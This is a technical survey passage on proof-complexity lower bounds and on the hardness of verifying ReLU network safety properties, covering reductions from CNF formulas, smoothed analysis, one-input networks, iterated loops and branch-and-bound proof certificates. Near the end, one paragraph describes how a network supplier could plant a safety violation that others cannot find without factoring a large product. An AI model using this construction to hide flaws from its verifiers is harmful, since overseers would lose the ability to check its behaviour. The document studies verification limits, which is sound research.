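The bound holds even if a proof may derive any inequality that follows from two earlier ones, so better rules for handling inequalities would not help. Most lower bounds for cutting planes share this feature because of how researchers prove them. They divide the variables between two people, Alice and Bob. To check an inequality, Alice and Bob each add up their own part, and then they only have to compare two numbers. A short refutation would therefore let them find a clause that their combined assignment violates with little communication, which the lower-bound proof shows is impossible.

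Fleming and colleagues recount that Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari found cutting planes proofs that refute the Tseitin formulas in quasi-polynomial length, where the exponent of n is only a power of log n. This disproved a long-standing conjecture that these formulas, which are exponentially hard for resolution, are exponentially hard for cutting planes too. Their result shows why a conjectured lower bound should not be treated as a limit on what can be proved.

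### Stabbing Planes and branch-and-cut solvers

Dadush and Tiwari translated their refutations from Stabbing Planes, a proof system that Beame and colleagues designed to model the solvers engineers use for integer programming. Integer programming means optimizing a linear function over the whole-number solutions of linear inequalities. The solvers use branch and cut, which alternates between splitting the problem into cases and adding cutting planes.

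A Stabbing Planes refutation starts with the set of all points, including fractional ones, that satisfy the given inequalities. It splits this set using a weighted sum a·x with integer coefficients and an integer b. One part contains the points where a·x ≤ b − 1, and the other contains those where a·x ≥ b. The region between them contains no integer points, so it can be safely discarded. The splitting continues until every part is empty, and a program can check quickly that a part is empty by linear programming. Most solvers split on a single variable, with x ≤ 0 on one side and x ≥ 1 on the other.

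For three pigeons and two holes, two splits are enough. The first separates the case where hole 1 contains at most one pigeon from the case where it contains at least two. The second case is empty because the inequalities for hole 1 allow a total of at most 3/2. Splitting the first case in the same way for hole 2 leaves only the part where the two holes contain at most two pigeons in total, which is also empty because there are three pigeons.

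Stabbing Planes can reproduce any cutting planes refutation with only a polynomial increase in length, as Beame and colleagues showed. For the opposite direction, Fleming and colleagues proved that a Stabbing Planes refutation of size s for a CNF formula with n variables, in which no coefficient exceeds c, translates into a cutting planes refutation of size

s · (cn)^(log s).

If c is at most quasi-polynomial in n, this translation turns an exponential lower bound for cutting planes into one for Stabbing Planes, so some formulas need Stabbing Planes refutations of size at least 2^(n^ε) for a constant ε > 0. The bound applies to every branch-and-cut solver that keeps its coefficients within that range, whatever heuristic it uses to choose its splits.

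For larger coefficients, the translation lengthens refutations too much to be useful. Dadush and Tiwari showed that refutations never need coefficients larger than about n^(n²), up to a constant in the exponent. But with c that large, even a short Stabbing Planes refutation could become a cutting planes refutation longer than any known lower bound. In November 2026, *Split Cuts in Fixed Integer Dimensions* still described the translation with the restriction on coefficients.

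### Frege systems and the trouble with parity

A Frege system is the textbook proof calculus. Each line of a proof is a formula built from "and", "or" and "not", and the system has a fixed, finite set of rules, such as deriving B from A and "A implies B". Extended Frege, which Cook and Reckhow used for their short pigeonhole proofs, also allows abbreviations for formulas, including formulas that contain earlier abbreviations.

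Researchers have proved lower bounds for Frege systems only by restricting the formulas allowed in a proof. Constant-depth Frege limits each formula to a fixed number of alternating layers of "and" and "or". An "or" of "and"s of variables, for example, has two layers. In 1988, Miklós Ajtai proved that the pigeonhole formula has no polynomial-length proofs at any fixed depth, and others later raised the bound to exponential.

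*Res(log) Proves Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds* (Davis and Robere, 2026) outlines the argument. It assigns most of the pigeons to random holes, which fixes most of the variables. A large "or" of small "and"s then usually simplifies to a formula that depends on only a few of the remaining pigeons. After one such round for each layer, every formula in a short proof is this simple. One can then label the formulas true or false so that the labels are consistent within each step of the proof. The given clauses are labeled true, and the rules lead only from true formulas to true ones, but the final contradiction is labeled false, so the proof cannot reach it.

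This method fails if formulas can count modulo 2. Fixing 90 of 100 variables does not simplify the statement "an odd number of these variables are true", which still depends on all of the other ten. Constant-depth Frege with added gates that count modulo a prime p is called AC0[p]-Frege. In September 2026, Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems and the lower bound problem for AC0[p]-Frege systems*, wrote that proof complexity researchers had been searching for lower bounds for this system for over thirty years.

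### Resolution over parities

The simplest version of the problem concerns resolution over parities, in which each line is an "or" of equations such as "x + y + z is odd". The Tseitin formulas have short refutations in this system because a proof can add equations. Until 2026, the exponential lower bounds for it applied only to proofs with a restricted shape, such as limited depth.

The first exponential bound for unrestricted proofs came from Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*. AI models produced the mathematics under Braun's direction, and the proof checker Lean verified it. In the bit version of the pigeonhole formula there are n = 2^ℓ holes, and each of the n + 1 pigeons has ℓ variables that spell out the number of its hole in binary. The clauses say that no two pigeons have the same number. For ℓ ≥ 32, Braun proved that every refutation has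 more than

exp(n / (32768ℓ²))

lines. At ℓ = 32 there are about 4.3 billion holes and the bound is e^128, or about 4 × 10^55 lines. The formula itself already has about 4 × 10^28 clauses at that size, far more than any computer could store. Braun made no attempt to improve the constants, so the theorem shows how proof length grows but says nothing about formulas of practical size.

### The common multiplier

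Braun's proof turns logic into arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each line becomes a polynomial that equals 0 when the line is true and 1 when it is false. Polynomial calculus is a proof system that derives new polynomials by adding existing ones or multiplying them by variables. A refutation ends with the constant 1, meaning 1 = 0. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. Alexander Razborov showed in 1998 that every polynomial calculus refutation of the pigeonhole formula contains a polynomial of degree above n/2. If short refutations over parities always turned into polynomials of low degree, a short refutation of the pigeonhole formula would contradict Razborov's theorem.

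This is difficult because an "or" of many equations becomes a product with one factor per equation, so its degree can be high. Braun represents lines with few independent equations exactly, using polynomials of limited degree. A line with many independent equations is false only when all of them fail, which happens for very few assignments. For these lines, Braun looks for a single low-degree polynomial f, called the common multiplier, that equals 0 at every assignment where any of these lines is false but is nonzero for at least one assignment.

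Multiplying a line L by f gives a polynomial that expresses "f = 0 or L". The steps of the proof remain valid, because if L follows from two earlier lines, then "f = 0 or L" follows from the multiplied versions of those lines. The lines with many independent equations become 0, and the final line changes from 1 to f. The result is a low-degree derivation of f from the pigeonhole clauses. Braun proves that no such derivation exists for any multiplier of the kind used here, so the short refutation cannot exist either.

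A short refutation guarantees that a suitable f exists, because each line imposes only a limited number of linear conditions on f's coefficients. For example, if f is a polynomial of degree at most 100 in 1,000 variables, making it vanish wherever a line with 100 independent equations is false uses up about 1/67,000 of the freedom in choosing its coefficients. If the refutation has fewer than 67,000 such lines, some freedom remains and a nonzero f exists. The exponential bound comes from the growth of this limit, which reaches about 10^48 lines with 10,000 variables, degree 1,000 and 1,000 independent equations.

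### From degree to length

*A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (Pang, October 2026) turned this idea into a general theorem, also with AI help. Pang replaces each line with a low-degree polynomial that is wrong for a few assignments, and then chooses f to cancel the errors. To build the polynomial, Pang gives each equation in the line the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and adds up a random selection of these values modulo 2. If the line is false, every value is 0, so the sum is 0. If the line is true, the sum is 1 with probability 1/2, so t independent sums are all 0 with probability only 2^(−t).

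The theorem applies to any formula with clauses of bounded width. If the formula has n variables and polynomial calculus cannot refute it in degree D, where D is not too small, then every refutation over parities with S lines satisfies

S ≥ exp(D² / (2048n)).

This has the same form as Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's relation between size and width, with degree in place of width, but the constant is much worse. If D is a tenth of n, the bound reaches 10^30 lines only at about 14 million variables.

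Because researchers already had good degree bounds, Pang obtained exponential length bounds for many formulas at once. These formulas include random 3-CNF formulas with at least eight clauses per variable, versions of the Tseitin formulas that count modulo 3 instead of modulo 2, and the ordinary pigeonhole formula, which Braun's theorem does not cover. The modulo 3 Tseitin formulas have short refutations when the equations in a proof are modulo 3 but only exponentially long ones when they are modulo 2, so being able to count modulo 2 does not help with counting modulo 3.

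Pang also related degree to length for AC0[p]-Frege, but the relation requires a degree extremely close to n/2. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, reached the necessary degree for depth 2, again with AI help. The formulas are random, with n · 2^k clauses of k literals each, where k grows with n but is at most proportional to log n. Almost all of them need degree above n/2 − 4n/√k, and their shortest depth-2 refutations have size n^Ω(√k).

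That bound grows faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. With a million variables and k = 20, it would be about n^4.5 if the constant in the exponent were 1, and the formula itself already has about n² clauses.

### Where the lower bounds stop

For depth 3, Pang's relation needs a degree that falls short of n/2 by much less than n/log n. Conneryd also proved that the random formulas above have refutations of too low a degree, so using the relation at depth 3 requires other formulas. Beyond that point, no one has proved superpolynomial lower bounds for any family of formulas.

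| Proof system | What a line can be | Longest proofs known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | an "or" of literals | exponential |
| Cutting planes | a linear inequality | exponential |
| Stabbing Planes, coefficients at most quasi-polynomial | a set defined by linear inequalities | exponential |
| Constant-depth Frege | a formula with a fixed number of layers | exponential |
| Resolution over parities | an "or" of equations modulo 2 | exponential |
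| AC0[p]-Frege, depth 2 | two layers, with gates that count modulo p | slightly more than polynomial |
| AC0[p]-Frege, depth 3 and above | more layers of the same kind | no superpolynomial bound |
| Frege | any formula | no superpolynomial bound |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with abbreviations | no superpolynomial bound |

On December 5, 2026, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed the general problem as open for AC0[p]-Frege, Frege and extended Frege. Candidates for hard formulas include statements that a function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. According to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), Razborov conjectured that Frege systems have no short proofs of any such statement, and Krajíček and Razborov conjectured the same for extended Frege. Raz's result on circuits for the satisfiability problem proves a case of this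 for resolution, a much weaker system.

Progress may come from the study of circuits, since Conneryd notes that lower bounds for Frege systems have historically followed lower bounds for circuits. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. These proofs show that certain polynomials need large circuits, but they do not give a lower bound on proof length.

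A person or AI system trying to prove a statement that is hard for resolution can use a stronger proof system instead. Nobody has shown that any family of true statements lacks short proofs in Frege or extended Frege. Proof assistants such as Lean use even stronger logics, so no known lower bound rules out the possibility that every true safety property of a ReLU network has a short proof in them. If NP ≠ coNP, some of these properties require long proofs, but nobody can yet name a family of properties that does.

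### When a short proof exists but is hard to find

A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable statement in time polynomial in the combined length of the statement and its shortest proof. A weak system such as truth tables can be automatable, because no proof is shorter than the full table, which a program can write out. Automatability matters most for systems in which some proofs are short.

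In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes their argument, which uses formulas about resolution itself. For any CNF formula F, another formula, Ref(F), expresses the claim that F has a resolution refutation of at most s lines, where s is a suitable polynomial in n, the number of variables in F. The variables of Ref(F) describe the supposed refutation line by line.

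If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so Ref(F) is false. Pavel Pudlák had shown that resolution can then refute Ref(F) in a number of steps polynomial in s. The argument uses an assignment that satisfies F. The clauses of F are true under this assignment, and each step of the supposed refutation derives a true clause from true clauses. The empty clause at the end would therefore have to be true, which is impossible.

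If F is unsatisfiable, this shortcut is not available. Atserias and Müller proved that resolution then needs at least 2^Ω(s/n) lines to refute Ref(F), if a refutation exists. With s = n³, this is 2^Ω(n²).

An algorithm that automated resolution could therefore decide in polynomial time whether F is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. It would run on Ref(F) for the time it needs to find Pudlák's short refutation. If it finds a refutation in that time, F is satisfiable, and otherwise F is unsatisfiable. So even distinguishing formulas with polynomial-length refutations from formulas whose refutations are all exponentially long is NP-hard.

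The theorem also applies to AI provers, because any model that produces its proofs in polynomially many steps is an algorithm. If P ≠ NP, every such prover will miss some short refutations. Training may still make a prover very good at the formulas that come up in practice, and the theorem does not bound how often hard cases occur there. When a prover stops without finding a refutation, its user can't always tell whether a short one exists.

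The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not change this, because it does not show that P = NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). It also has no practical effect on proof search for now. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new satisfiability algorithm is faster than brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables.

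Algorithms with weaker guarantees exist. Pang describes one that searches for polynomial calculus refutations in order of increasing degree. If a formula with n variables and short clauses has a refutation over parities with S lines, the search succeeds within about n^√(n ln S) steps, ignoring constants. When n is large and S is polynomial in n, this is far fewer than the 2^n steps needed to try every assignment. But for 1,000 variables and a million lines, the bound exceeds 10^350 steps, while trying every assignment takes about 10^301.

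### Proof search in stronger systems

Moving to a stronger system can make short proofs exist without making them easy to find. Davis and Robere list cutting planes and polynomial calculus among the systems that are not automatable unless P = NP. Nobody has proved this for constant-depth Frege on CNF formulas, and Arteche and colleagues explain why Atserias and Müller's method does not carry over directly. The method relies on a short refutation of Ref(F) implying that F is satisfiable. But constant-depth Frege also has quasi-polynomial-length proofs of some resolution lower bounds for unsatisfiable formulas. A fairly short refutation of Ref(F) might then mean that F is unsatisfiable but hard for resolution, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

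Proof search in constant-depth Frege may still be hard. Arteche and colleagues proved that, from a certain depth upward, an algorithm that finds proofs of resolution lower bounds in quasi-polynomial time can be converted into one that finds proofs of all formulas in quasi-polynomial time. An AI system that could reliably and quickly prove resolution lower bounds could therefore be converted into a good general prover.

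*The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) shows that extended Frege has short proofs of a propositional form of the Atserias–Müller theorem. The evidence that extended Frege is not automatable comes from cryptography. Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1998 that if it were automatable, large integers could be factored in polynomial time.

The argument reduces decrypting a message to searching for a proof. Suppose an encrypted message hides one bit and has only one possible decryption. The statements "this message decrypts to 0" and "this message decrypts to 1" can't both be true, and for a suitable encryption method based on factoring, extended Frege has a short proof of this. If the hidden bit is 1, inserting the real decryption into that proof leaves a short refutation of "this message decrypts to 0". An eavesdropper could therefore run an automating algorithm on that statement for a limited time.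 The bit would be 1 if the algorithm found a refutation and 0 if it didn't.

If factoring is hard for ordinary computers, then no AI prover running on them can find every short extended Frege proof in polynomial time. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than an NP-hardness result would be, because factoring may be easy even if P ≠ NP. It also doesn't limit provers on large quantum computers, which could factor integers efficiently.

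## How hard formulas become hard neural networks

Every lower bound so far concerns formulas. These bounds matter for neural networks because a simple program can turn any CNF formula into a ReLU network that is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists call this translation a reduction. A proof that the network is safe therefore also proves that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

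### The first reductions

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an early verifier for ReLU networks, along with the first argument that the search for a violating input is NP-complete. Their reduction gives each variable of a 3-CNF formula its own input, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause whose literals have the values a, b and c becomes

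1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

The value of a clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these values, so when every input is 0 or 1, its output equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

But a network also takes inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, every literal has the value 1/2, and every clause counts as satisfied because 1 − 3/2 is negative. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding two units per variable to compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, so it excludes none of them. They used ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 instead, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1.

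Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. A violating input is a short witness only if its numbers have few digits, which Katz and colleagues had not shown. Their own witness is a list of which units are active. Once this list is fixed, finding a matching input is a linear program, and any solvable linear program has a solution with polynomially many digits.

Sälzer and Lange proved that even networks with a single hidden layer and a single output are hard to verify. For a formula with n variables, their network takes n inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of |x − 1/2| over all inputs x, minus a penalty for each unsatisfied clause. The sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, so the output reaches n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. Another version has more layers but uses only 0, one negative number and one positive number as weights and constants.

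Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a small input set doesn't help either. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Their network has one input per node and outputs the sum of w·|x − y| over all edges, where w is the edge's weight and x and y are the inputs for its two ends. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The output is positive for some input exactly when such a split exists.

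Halving all the inputs of this network halves its output, so if a positive output occurs anywhere, it also occurs arbitrarily close to the point where all inputs are 0. Adding suitable constants can move this point anywhere. A small input set usually helps a verifier that checks small changes to one image, because most units can't switch within the set. In this network, every unit switches at the center of the set, so shrinking the set leaves all of them undecided.

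### Four units per clause

Soltanalian's reduction from July 2026 also uses one hidden layer and one output, and it gives an exact formula for the network's maximum. It takes a formula with m clauses of three literals each. As before, a literal has the value x or 1 − x, where x is its variable's input between 0 and 1. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- three literal units, one for each literal value v, which compute ReLU(v − 1/2) and enter the output with weight 2/3
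- one overflow unit, which computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and enters the output with weight −1

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the contribution of a clause depends only on how many of its literals are true.

| True literals | Literal units add | Overflow unit adds | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
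| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The overflow unit removes the surplus when a clause has more than one true literal, so the output is a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Let u* be the least number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian proves that over all inputs between 0 and 1,

max g = (m − u*)/3.

Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 must not do better than assignments, and we can check this one clause at a time:

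1. A literal unit adds 0 if v is at most 1/2 and (2v − 1)/3 otherwise. In both cases this is at most v/3, so the three literal units together add at most L.
2. If L is above 1/3, the overflow unit subtracts L − 1/3. Every clause therefore contributes at most 1/3, whatever the inputs are.
3. Now round every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounding up. If the rounded assignment breaks a clause, all three literal values were at most 1/2 before rounding. The literal units then added nothing, and the clause contributed at most 0.

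Rounding thus never lowers the contribution of any clause, and some assignment reaches the maximum.

The smallest interesting case has three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, from "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" to "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". The network has 4 × 8 = 32 ReLUs. Every assignment breaks exactly one clause, so u* = 1 and the maximum output is 7/3, which the network reaches at all eight corners of the input cube. At the center, where every input is 1/2, the output is −4/3, because the literal units output 0 and each overflow unit subtracts 1/6.

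For comparison, Soltanalian replaces the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", which is false when all inputs are 0, with a second copy of another clause. The new formula is satisfiable and its network also has 32 ReLUs, but the maximum is 8/3. With a threshold of 5/2, the first network is safe and the second is not, although they differ in only four units. Bounding each unit separately gives an upper bound of 8 for the first network, which is too high to prove it safe.

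### From networks back to proofs

Because u* is a whole number, the maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the safety property g(x) ≤ (m − 1)/3 holds for all inputs.

Suppose that in some proof system, every safe network had a certificate of polynomial length, meaning data that lets an independent checker confirm that the network is safe. The certificate for an unsatisfiable formula's network would then refute the formula, because the checker could build the network from the formula and check the certificate. The argument also covers formulas with clauses of more than three literals, because new variables can split those clauses into clauses of three. Every unsatisfiable CNF formula would therefore have a short refutation, and by Cook and Reckhow's theorem NP would equal coNP.

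So if NP ≠ coNP, no proof system, including any that people or AI systems might invent, has polynomial-length certificates for all safe ReLU networks. But NP ≠ coNP is an unproved conjecture, and we can't tell from this result which networks have only long certificates.

Lower bounds for particular proof systems apply to specific formulas, which we can also write as networks. The pigeonhole formula for eleven pigeons and ten holes has 561 clauses. Splitting the long clauses brings the total to 638, so the network has 2,552 ReLUs. Its output never exceeds 637/3 because eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Haken's bound applies to this safety property if the verifier's reasoning amounts to resolution on the original clauses, but not if the verifier can use counting arguments.

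Some properties are even harder to verify. In *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, Sirri (2025) considered networks trained to recognize satisfiable 3-CNF formulas. Such a network is sound if it never accepts an unsatisfiable formula, though it may reject some satisfiable ones. Sirri proved that verifying soundness is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains coNP and is probably larger. Even a counterexample can be hard to check, because confirming it requires a proof that the formula the network accepted is unsatisfiable.

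### Adding noise to the weights

The gadgets above rely on exact weights such as 2/3 and 1/3, which no training run would produce. If hardness depended on these exact values, slightly changing the weights would remove it. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is exponentially slow on some carefully built problems but fast on average once random noise is added to their coefficients. In this type of study, called smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the problem, noise changes it, and the running time is averaged over the noise only.

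Soltanalian's main theorem is that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network, even after random noise is added to its weights and constants, unless randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists think they can't, but assuming this is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. The noise is an independent normally distributed error on each weight and constant, with standard deviation 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. The original values lie between −1 and 1, so this is roughly the rounding error of a 16-bit floating-point number near 1.

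The reduction has to change for this result because one unsatisfied clause lowers the maximum by only 1/3 however large the formula is, while the noise affects up to about 14m numbers, where m is the number of clauses, and its total effect grows with m. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem of Johan Håstad that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, and a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. On average, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m anywhere in the input box. The probability that it makes the answer wrong is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

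Simulations with the 32-ReLU networks show the same effect at much higher noise. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of each network, giving each copy its own inputs and adding the outputs together. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.042 left the correct answer unchanged in about 70% of trials with one copy and 99% with 128. At 0.063, adding copies no longer brought the share of unchanged answers close to 100%, so strong enough noise does destroy the encoded formula.

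The theorem is about running time, but the construction also makes short certificates unlikely. If most noisy versions of every safe network had short certificates, you could convince a skeptic that a formula is unsatisfiable. The skeptic would draw the noise, and you would supply the certificate for the resulting network. Complexity theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have short interactive proofs of this kind, for reasons similar to why they doubt that NP = coNP.

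### Networks with few inputs

All of these reductions need many inputs, usually one for each variable. When a network has few inputs and few layers, a verifier can list every region of the input space on which the network is linear. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each has at most about n^(hd) such regions, and the verifier solves one linear program for each. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units has up to about a million regions with three inputs and 10^20 with ten.

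An algorithm would be much better if the exponential part of its running time depended only on d. Such an algorithm exists for the related question of whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Froese and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper that checking (d + 1)^d cases is enough, however many units the layer has. For ten input variables, that is about 26 billion cases.

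Verification probably has no such algorithm. The 2025 paper reduces a clique problem to it. Each node of a graph has one of k colors, and the question is whether k nodes, one of each color, are all joined to one another. The network has only k inputs, and each input selects a node by its number:

- For each color, a group of units adds 1 to the output when the input equals the number of a node of that color, and nothing when it is far from all of them.
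- For each pair of colors, another group adds 1 when the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two joined nodes.

Each node is numbered from a list in which every pair of numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, so the sum of two nodes' numbers identifies the edge between them. For example, if the first color has nodes 1 and 2 and the second has nodes 4 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from nodes 2 and 4. For three colors, the maximum output is 3 + 3 = 6 if the clique exists and at most 5 otherwise.

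Researchers widely believe that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial, for any function f. The reduction turns k into the number of inputs, d, so if they are right, no algorithm can verify networks in time f(d) times a fixed polynomial, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues proved that each additional hidden layer moves the problem to a higher level in a hierarchy of complexity classes that are probably harder still.

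They also concluded that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the regions essentially the best possible method. This stronger claim assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI has since refuted. The clique-based result depends on a weaker assumption, which the refutation leaves open.

### One input and four units per layer

With a fixed number of inputs and layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time. But if the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four units in each layer, as Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026).

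A single number then has to encode the values of all n variables. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If the first variable is true and the second is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, no valid input lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function can give the first digit by rising from 1 to 3 in that gap.

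The network processes the clauses one after another:

1. It computes the first digit, which is 1 for the input 7/16.
2. It multiplies the input by 4 and subtracts this digit, which leaves 3/4, the number whose only digit is 3.
3. It attaches the first digit at the end, which gives 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. After n such rotations, the original input is back and the next clause can begin.

A second number tracks whether the clauses hold. It rises to at least 3/4 at the start of each clause and drops by 3/4 when the network finds a true literal. At the end it is 0 only if every clause had a true literal. For the two clauses "p or not q" and "not p or q", the input 7/16 makes p true and q false, which breaks the second clause, so the output is 3/4. The input 5/16 makes both variables true, so the output is 0.

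Three units per layer are enough for this if all inputs are valid encodings. But the verifier has to cover every number between 0 and 1, and an invalid input could produce a 0 by accident. Each rotation also multiplies small deviations by 4, so after m clauses with n rotations each, an error can grow by a factor of about 4^(mn). Bournez and colleagues solved this by applying a small subnetwork n times. Its final output is 0 only extremely close to the 2^n valid inputs, and the fourth unit carries this output to the end. Networks with one unit per layer are easy to verify, and the two- and three-unit cases remain open when every input between 0 and 1 is allowed.

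Checking that no input causes a violation is also coNP-complete for these networks. So if NP ≠ coNP, even networks with one input and four units per layer don't all have short safety proofs.

### Networks that run in a loop

A network that steers a machine runs many times, and each output affects the next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm studied the simplest version of this feedback loop. Their network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given box ever leads into a given target region, such as a set of unsafe states.

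They showed that such a loop can carry out the computation of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Two of the numbers encode the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position, again with the base-4 digits 1 and 3, and a third holds intermediate results. The fourth starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and stays positive from then on. In the target region, this number must be 0, so starting points with invalid digits can't produce false alarms. How hard the question is then depends on the number of steps.

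| Limit on the number of steps | Can the loop reach the target? | Proofs that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| at most polynomial in the size of the question | NP-complete | not all of polynomial length, if NP ≠ coNP |
| any number written in binary | NEXP-complete | not all of polynomial length |
| none | undecidable | no proof system has one for every true case |

In the second row, a limit with 100 binary digits allows about 10^30 steps. NEXP is like NP, except that its witnesses may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. If some proof system had polynomial-length proofs for all true claims of this type, the two classes would be equal. So in every proof system, some true safety claims about these loops have no polynomial-length proofs. This result does not depend on any conjecture.

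Without a limit on the steps, some true claims have no proof in a given proof system, as in Gödel's theorem. If every true claim had a proof, an algorithm could list all the proofs and so decide a question that Bournez and colleagues proved undecidable.

The NP-hardness also holds for networks with six units per layer that use common smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, instead of ReLU. It holds even if the verifier may give either answer when the output comes within a small tolerance of the target region.

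But both constructions with base-4 digits need exact numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has room for about 12 base-4 digits, so on ordinary hardware the one-input network could represent assignments to only about 12 variables, and a program could try all 4,096 of them. A loop with four such numbers has at most 2^128 states, so it must eventually repeat itself. This makes the question decidable, although there are far too many states to check one by one. Bournez and colleagues note that their loop has to magnify small differences, because each move along the tape multiplies a number by 4. They expect loops that never increase the distance between two points to be easier, but this is unproved.

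### Constructed and trained networks

All of these results use networks whose weights were chosen to encode a formula, a graph or a machine. Such theorems show that a class of networks contains hard members, but not how common they are. Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and weights of both signs. Restricting the architecture therefore won't exclude the hard cases, but a trained network can meet the same requirements and still be easy to verify.

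Katz and colleagues had early evidence of this. Their verifier proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Soltanalian's theorem comes closest to covering weights that nobody chose deliberately, but it still starts with a network designed by an adversary and then adds noise. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict how long it takes to verify trained networks.

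Chvátal and Szemerédi could prove that almost all random 3-CNF formulas are hard for resolution because the formulas are drawn by an exact rule. A similar theorem about trained networks would need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces and of the properties that people want to verify. None of the reductions provides such a description.

The theorems are directly relevant when the supplier of a network may not want others to find its flaws. A supplier could multiply two large primes, encode the statement that two unknown numbers have this product as a CNF formula, and turn the formula into a network with Soltanalian's reduction. The supplier knows an input that violates the safety property, because the two primes give a satisfying assignment. Anyone else who found a violation could round the inputs to 0 and 1 and read off the factors, so finding a violation is at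 least as hard as factoring the product.

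## The proofs that neural network verifiers produce

Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound. They compute an upper bound on the network's output and, if it is too high to prove the safety property, split a unit into its active and inactive cases and try again in each. Whether every safe network has a short proof of some kind depends on whether NP = coNP. But we can show, without assuming any conjecture, that some safe networks need exponentially long branch-and-bound proofs.

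In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Before that, users had to trust a report of safety, even though verifiers contain bugs and calculate with rounded numbers.

### A tree with a certificate at every leaf

The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each inner node splits one ReLU, with one branch for the active case and one for the inactive case. Each leaf is a case in which the verifier has derived a contradiction from the assumption that some input violates the property. Since every split covers both cases, a contradiction at every leaf proves the property for all inputs.

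At a leaf, the verifier works only with linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, these have no common solution exactly when we can multiply each one by a non-negative number and add the results so that all variables cancel and a false statement such as 0 ≥ 1 remains. The multipliers are called a Farkas certificate, and checking one takes only multiplication and addition.

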